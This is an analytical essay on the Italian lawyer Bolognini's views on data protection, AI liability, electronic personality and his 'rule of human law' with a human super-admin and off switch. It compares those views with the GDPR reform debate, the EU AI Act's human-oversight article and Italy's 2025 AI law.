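Storage limitation requires the hospital to delete data, or make them anonymous, once it no longer needs them, but the developers will want old records to retrain and test the system. Bolognini pointed to the speed at which machines produce results as a problem for accuracy. Predictions are probably a greater difficulty than speed. If the system gives a patient a 70% chance of returning to hospital and she stays well, it is hard to say whether the hospital held inaccurate data about her. He also listed accountability, because he doubted that anyone could hold an autonomous object to account.

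He then asked whether thousands of start-ups were "outlaws". He answered with a passage in the GDPR's preamble stating that data protection is not an absolute right and that the law must balance it against other rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. In the interview that February, he had called the GDPR a first step, but "not entirely adequate" for AI. In this context, he predicted that data law would increasingly become the law of AI and warned that a rigid reading of the principles could outlaw big data analytics.

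The prediction was about half right. In spring 2023, the Garante used the GDPR to act against ChatGPT, and the service went offline in Italy for about a month. The EU had no AI statute then, but it has since passed the AI Act. That law sets duties according to a system's risk, whether or not the system uses personal data, so data law is now one of two main bodies of EU law on AI.

His warning has not come true so far. Analytics remains legal, and in December 2024 the EDPB accepted that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop AI models if they pass the usual balancing test. Companies must do that balancing case by case and can get it wrong.

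### The digital omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One proposal covers the AI Act, and another covers the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive, the law behind cookie banners. Among other things, the Commission wanted to confirm in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interest as a legal basis for developing AI, and to narrow the definition of personal data. The European Parliament's official summary describes the GDPR changes as targeted amendments that leave the regulation's core intact.

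The Institute wanted to go further. After holding a public discussion in Rome that September, it published a position paper, *Proposals for improving the Digital Omnibus*, on 10 February 2026. Its proposals closely follow Bolognini's 2019 list. They include practical transparency aimed at explainable AI, longer storage for lawful reuse, and an approach to accuracy suited to AI systems' evaluations of people.

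The paper also proposes a looser idea of data minimisation that would weigh privacy against the prevention of bias, and this is its best argument. A company that wants to know whether its hiring software treats women unfairly has to know which applicants are women, so collecting too little data can hurt the people the rule protects. The Institute would also replace the GDPR's "high level" of protection with an "adequate level", which is much harder to defend as a technical repair because it lowers the aim of the law.

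Critics of the omnibus think AI makes the limits in the existing rules more necessary. In *The Shadow of the Great Reset of European Privacy*, Bernardi (2025) found it paradoxical to reopen the GDPR just as AI was intruding further into private life. Bernardi is the president of Federprivacy, and Bolognini had spoken at the association's conference that June. The US digital rights group EFF welcomed the plan for automatic consent settings but expected the package as a whole to weaken privacy significantly. In *The Digital Omnibus and the Main Proposed Amendments to the GDPR*, Di Anselmo objected that changes presented as simplification affect the scope of the GDPR's obligations.

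There is also an economic reply to the claim that strict rules hold Europe back. Commenting on the Commission's plans before their publication, Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, conceded that removing gender bias from prediction models in online retail raises costs by 8% to 10%. But it argued that privacy makes consumers more willing to buy, and that large American technology companies might gain the most from looser rules. If that is right, the reform could fail in its stated aim of making Europe more competitive.

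The critics have the better case on the principles. In 2019 Bolognini complained that officials might read the GDPR too rigidly, but regulators and the Court of Justice have since read it more flexibly than he feared, so there is less need to rewrite it. The Institute's point about bias should be addressed, but a narrow exception for testing AI systems would do that without lowering the standard for everyone.

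Lawmakers have not settled the matter. In *Possible Overlaps Between Different Legal Acts in the Field of Digital Legislation*, a study for a European Parliament committee, Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026) separate the parts of the package that simplify administration from those that change safeguards in substance. They list legal certainty and enforcement capacity among the main points of dispute. According to *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, some of the most disputed GDPR amendments seemed by March 2026 to be losing support among national governments in the Council. EDRi still wanted the whole package rejected. The Council has since approved the AI part, which postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Digital Omnibus*. The GDPR part still faced resistance over its definitions, legal grounds for using data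 and rules on cookies.

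## His case for keeping machines under human law

The GDPR assumes that some person or organisation always decides how personal data is used and can answer for those decisions. In the 2018 pamphlet, Bolognini argued that autonomous machines would undermine this assumption throughout the law. He concluded that people should be subject only to law made by humans, which he called the "rule of human law", and that a human must always be able to switch a machine off.

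### Who answers for a machine

His argument starts with how responsibility works today. People control the things and animals they own, people are subject to the law, and the state punishes those who break it. This also applies to organisations that the law treats as persons, because there are humans inside them, such as the directors who vote on a company's decisions.

Bolognini called it an illusion that there is always an owner who can answer for what an object does, and he doubted that the authorities could fine one. He thought intelligent objects would not fit that assumption, because they take in data, exchange it with other objects and act on the result. In his example, an insulin pump gives a patient a fatal double dose. If the doctor prescribed the right amount, the manufacturer tested the pump properly, and a software company wrote the program that works out each dose from the patient's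 data, all three can truthfully say that they did not choose that dose.

But someone can still be responsible, because the law often makes people answer for things they did not choose. In Italy the owner of a dog generally pays if it bites someone, and the maker of a defective product pays even if nobody proves carelessness. Bolognini mentioned a "zoological" school of lawyers who would treat the owner of a self-driving car like the owner of a pet. Under the GDPR a data controller has to be a person or an organisation, though Bolognini said in his 2019 slides on AI and profiling that controllers can now be mere objects. A hospital that decides to use the pump's data for its own purposes is a controller, however independently the pump works.

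His argument about proof is stronger. As of May 2026, Italian courts had not ruled on a claim for harm specific to AI, according to the law firm Chiomenti's chapter in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). Under the ordinary rules, a victim must prove wrongful conduct, damage and a causal link between them, which is hard if nobody can see how the system reached its decision. A new EU directive on product liability covers software and AI and helps claimants get evidence from companies. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. The Commission proposed another directive that would have let courts presume causation in some AI cases, but withdrew it in February 2025.

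It is odd, then, that Bolognini dismissed civil liability, the question of who pays for damage, as a "trifling" matter that tighter compulsory insurance could settle. This is partly compatible with his claim that there may be no responsible party, since insurance can pay the patient's family even if nobody can establish who was at fault. But a law on compulsory insurance has to specify who must buy the policy, and that party is then responsible, at least for the money. His claim is then only that there may be nobody to blame.

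The question of who pays for damage also matters for keeping machines under control, because whoever pays has a reason to prevent it. If every hospital paid the same flat premium, a careless one would save nothing by checking its pumps. Bolognini seems to have become less sure of his answer, since the 2019 slides list compulsory insurance, product liability, strict liability and the pet-owner model, each with a question mark. Around 2024, Italy had no insurance designed specifically for AI, although insurers could adapt their existing policies, according to Legal 500's *What are your countries legal definitions of “artificial intelligence”?*.

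### Algorithms as rules

Bolognini cared more about power than about compensation. An algorithm that controls a door decides who may enter and enforces the decision in the same act, but people can ignore a "no entry" sign and argue their case to a judge afterwards. He took the idea that "code is law" from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, and the phrase "auto-installing rules" from Carlo Blengino, a criminal lawyer in Turin. He also thought such doors made the sociologist Max Weber's definition of the state obsolete. Weber said the state holds a monopoly on the legitimate use of force, but a locked door also uses a kind of force, and the rule behind it may come from a private company's software.

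He did not think human rules were always fair. His example was a tax office's program that flags people who spend more than expected on certain goods. Taxpayers can object that the officials who chose the criteria were biased, and the officials work under laws that an elected parliament passed. He asked what would happen if another program chose the criteria instead.

One of his examples is a company with no humans in charge. The founders go to a notary and attach an algorithm to the company's statute, which provides that the algorithm will make every decision after their first. The company could still own property and sign contracts, even though no humans would be running it. He said a political party could be set up the same way, and that at least one Italian movement seemed to like the idea.

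The 2019 slides give two pieces of evidence that this could happen. In 2014 a venture capital fund in Hong Kong announced that it had appointed a program called Vital as a director, and the American law professor Lynn LoPucki later argued that a company in Delaware could exist without human directors or shareholders. Neither is very strong, because Vital was not a director under Hong Kong law and the fund treated it as an observer, while LoPucki was describing a legal possibility. An Italian notary would probably refuse Bolognini's statute, since Italian company law is written for directors who are liable for how they run the company.

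He expected algorithms in the workplace to replace employers more than employees. He meant that staff would struggle to press demands on an automated supervisor or to contest checks they could not perceive. A case in food delivery partly supports his prediction. In December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had discriminated against its riders through its ranking system, which marked down riders who cancelled a shift late, regardless of whether they were ill or on strike. "Managers" would have been a better word than "employers", because the software was doing a manager's job but the unions still had an employer to sue, and they won.

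Italian employers have had to disclose automated decision-making systems since 2022, and Italy's 2025 AI law requires human oversight of consequential decisions at work, according to Chambers.

### The super-admin and the crying doll

The rule of law means that no ruler is above the law. Bolognini pointed out that Western countries had struggled to free themselves from absolute kings and dictators, who were at least human, and he feared that they would now build "robotic Sun Kings". He therefore wanted to change "the rule of law" to "the rule of human law", under which an algorithm must never generate public law and robots must answer to human law as kings do.

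To make this work, he borrowed the idea of a super-admin from computing. Most large systems have several administrators with different powers. The super-admin can give powers to the others or take them away, trace the code back to its source and turn the whole system off. Bolognini wanted every AI system to have at least one human super-admin, no artificial super-admins, and an on/off button that only humans can control. The super-admin would also have to obey human law, so engineers would not have unlimited power.

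The idea came to him at a family dinner in the hills near Bologna. His youngest daughter had an internet-connected doll, Matteo, that imitated the needs of a newborn baby. It began to scream, and nobody could stop it because it had no off button and its battery was sealed inside. Bolognini eventually carried it into the woods, and by the next morning its battery was dead.

It's a good story, but it's a better argument for the button than for the super-admin. The manufacturer may well have been able to change Matteo's software over the internet. If so, the doll had a human super-admin all evening, but that didn't help the people at the table. People affected by a system need different powers from the person in charge of it, and Bolognini's rule guarantees only that some human has control.

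The ban on laws from algorithms has a similar weakness. If a language model drafts a bill and a parliament passes it after a quick reading, the law is unacceptable on Bolognini's wording because an algorithm generated it. But his reasons for the ban support accepting the law, since voters can still blame the members who passed it. Its acceptability probably depends on whether those members understood the bill and could have changed it, and human authorship is only a rough guide to that.

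The 2019 slides extend the worry to courts. They cite a report that Estonia wanted a "robot judge" for small claims, with a human judge able to revise its decisions. Estonia's justice ministry later denied having such a project. The slides also cite the American case of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had seen a risk score from a commercial program with a secret method. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to let them decide the sentence, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In both examples, a human had the final decision. But Loomis complained that he could not challenge how the program had reached its score, and a human super-admin would not have made that possible.

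### How much control a switch gives

An off switch works only if someone knows when to use it and has time to. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. The software was much simpler than a modern AI system and the staff had full access to the servers, but they could not work out what was wrong, and one of their attempted repairs made the problem worse. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

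Bolognini discussed a 2017 open letter to the United Nations in which more than a hundred founders of AI and robotics companies warned about autonomous weapons, and he highlighted their point that humans would have no time to understand what was happening. He also wrote that nobody can predict a neural network's decisions with certainty. He still proposed a human "commander-in-chief" as the remedy, although that person would face the same difficulties.

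An off switch is also of limited use for the insulin pump. Turning the pump off after it has injected a double dose doesn't remove the insulin, and leaving it off for long would endanger a patient who depends on it. A better safeguard would be a separate device that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum. If that device could also stop the pump, it would break Bolognini's rule as written, because he wanted only humans to control the switch. Humans should be able to overrule such a device, but forbidding it would be a mistake.

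The EU's AI Act contains a more careful version of his demand. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems, which would almost certainly include an AI-controlled insulin pump, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions and override its output. They must also be aware of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. A stop button or similar procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state, which addresses the danger of cutting off a patient's insulin. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

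Under Article 14, the button is therefore only one part of control, whereas Bolognini came close to treating it as the whole. But he wanted a switch on every AI system, and Article 14 does not cover most of them. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, although autonomous weapons were one of his main worries. The digital omnibus has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. No statute can make an opaque model understandable, so a well-trained nurse with a stop button may still be unable to tell that a plausible dose is wrong.

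Some companies now agree with the principle. Microsoft's draft code, published in September 2026, also requires its models to accept shutdown, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

### Electronic personality

In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission to study several ways of dealing with damage by robots. These included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. In the resolution's annex, Parliament told designers to build in kill switches, so some supporters of electronic personality also wanted people to be able to switch robots off.

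The main reason for the idea was the problem Bolognini himself described, that if a robot learns and acts independently, a victim may be unable to trace the harm to a particular human. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who led the work, compared the status to that of companies, which can sue and be sued, and said it might be useful at least for compensation. A robot with its own money or insurance could pay the victim directly. She added that this was not for the near future.

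In the 2019 Diocesi di Cremona interview, Bolognini said that making an object legally responsible would be a serious mistake for humanity. It would give the object a share of "sovereignty", he argued, and humans could then become subject to its choices. He said intelligent systems must be designed so that a human always has the last word.

This does not fully answer Delvaux, because a legal person does not need power over anyone. The law could let a robot hold an insurance fund, and nothing else, while its owner kept every right to turn it off. Bolognini's own example also suggests that he focused on the wrong area of law. If founders could hand a company to an algorithm, they would do so under ordinary company law, and refusing to recognise electronic persons would not stop them.

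A better objection to electronic personality is that it might let manufacturers escape liability. A company could assign its riskiest decisions to a robot with a small fund and leave victims to sue the robot. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic personality in April 2018, and in October 2020 the European Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. Bolognini had argued for the same position, though there is no sign that his argument about sovereignty decided the outcome.

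### Reason, madness and feeling

In his 2019 slides, Bolognini gives another reason to reject electronic personality. He asks how anyone could hold something liable if it cannot consciously suffer, and quotes the poet Fernando Pessoa on faking pain. But companies cannot suffer either, and the law regularly fines them. Bolognini could reply that those fines reach the people who own and run the companies.

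Bolognini had already struggled in the pamphlet with whether machines can feel. Early on he imagines a spiteful robot and a neurotic refrigerator, but later he argues that robot soldiers are dangerous because they have no fear, pain or conscience. He noticed the contradiction and replied that he expects robots to have emotions oneday, but inhuman ones that would make them less attentive to what people need. This answer is consistent, but it is a guess. His case does not depend on it, because a weapon that ignores a surrender is dangerous whether it has inhuman emotions or none.

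He also did not resolve a tension in his view of reason. He wrote that humans will be able to control machines as long as they are rational, and that the real danger is their irrationality. But in the last chapter, he blamed the worst war crimes on "hyper-rationalisations", in which people apply abstract formulas to society and lose sight of individuals. He concluded that perfect calculation is closer to insanity than human feeling is.

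He may have meant two different things. A machine can be rational in the sense that its owner can predict and direct it, and still do terrible things because its owner wants it to. On that reading, controllable machines are safe only if their owners are decent, which is a good reason to put the super-admin under the law as well. But he never drew the distinction. The historical claim is also one-sided, because fear and hatred, as well as cold theory, drove the Rwandan genocide, which he mentions elsewhere in the book. He conceded in passing that human wickedness was at odds with his arguments against AI.

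### What he has said since 2020

Conference records and legal guides show that Bolognini has kept working on AI since 2020, but they contain few of his opinions. His speaker page for the Venice conference lists an Italian session on AI and personal data in April 2022 and the closing discussion of the AI sessions in June 2024. On 12 May 2025 he joined a panel on who is responsible when an AI-based decision goes wrong, with speakers from Meta, the certification company SGS and Luxembourg's data protection authority. He had asked the same question in 2018. The organisers' description also mentions the role certification might play, which is close to his work for Europrivacy, but it does not report what he said.

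He also co-wrote a comparative guide to Italian AI law with Balboni, Davide Baldini and Jacopo Dirutigliano, according to Legal 500's *ICT Legal Consulting*. His firm sells advice on complying with the AI Act and "ethical and data protection impact assessments", according to its entry in Chambers' *Firm Profile* (2025). He had recommended these assessments in the 2019 conference slides as a check to carry out while designing a system.

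These records don't include his views on generative AI, the AI Act, Italy's own AI law or the Garante's action against ChatGPT. He has written for national newspapers and appears on radio and television, so he may well have commented there. There is also no clear evidence that he has changed his mind about the rule of human law or dropped it. The phrase is missing from the speaker page and the firm's profile, but one wouldn't expect to find a theory of law in either.

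Events have tested his ideas all the same. The Garante acted against ChatGPT partly because its maker, OpenAI, had no legal basis for collecting masses of personal data to train its algorithms, according to La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia raccoglie illecitamente dati personali* (2023). It also objected that OpenAI had not informed the people concerned. The regulator then offered to suspend its order if the company made the required changes by 30 April, according to Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023). The model was far more opaque than a talking doll, yet the regulator could easily identify a company to hold responsible. That would be harder with the insulin pump, because the complaint against OpenAI concerned its handling of data rather than a particular decision by its machine.

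Italy's AI law, Law 132/2025, is closer to what he wanted. It took effect on 10 October 2025 and made Italy the first EU country with a general national law on AI, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *La nuova legge italiana sull’IA* (2025). Under it, only human judges may interpret the law, assess evidence and decide cases. Public bodies may use AI to support their decisions, but an official remains responsible for them. Lawyers like Bolognini may use AI only to support their own work, and must tell clients which systems they use. The law does not mention a super-admin, and there is no evidence that he helped to write it.
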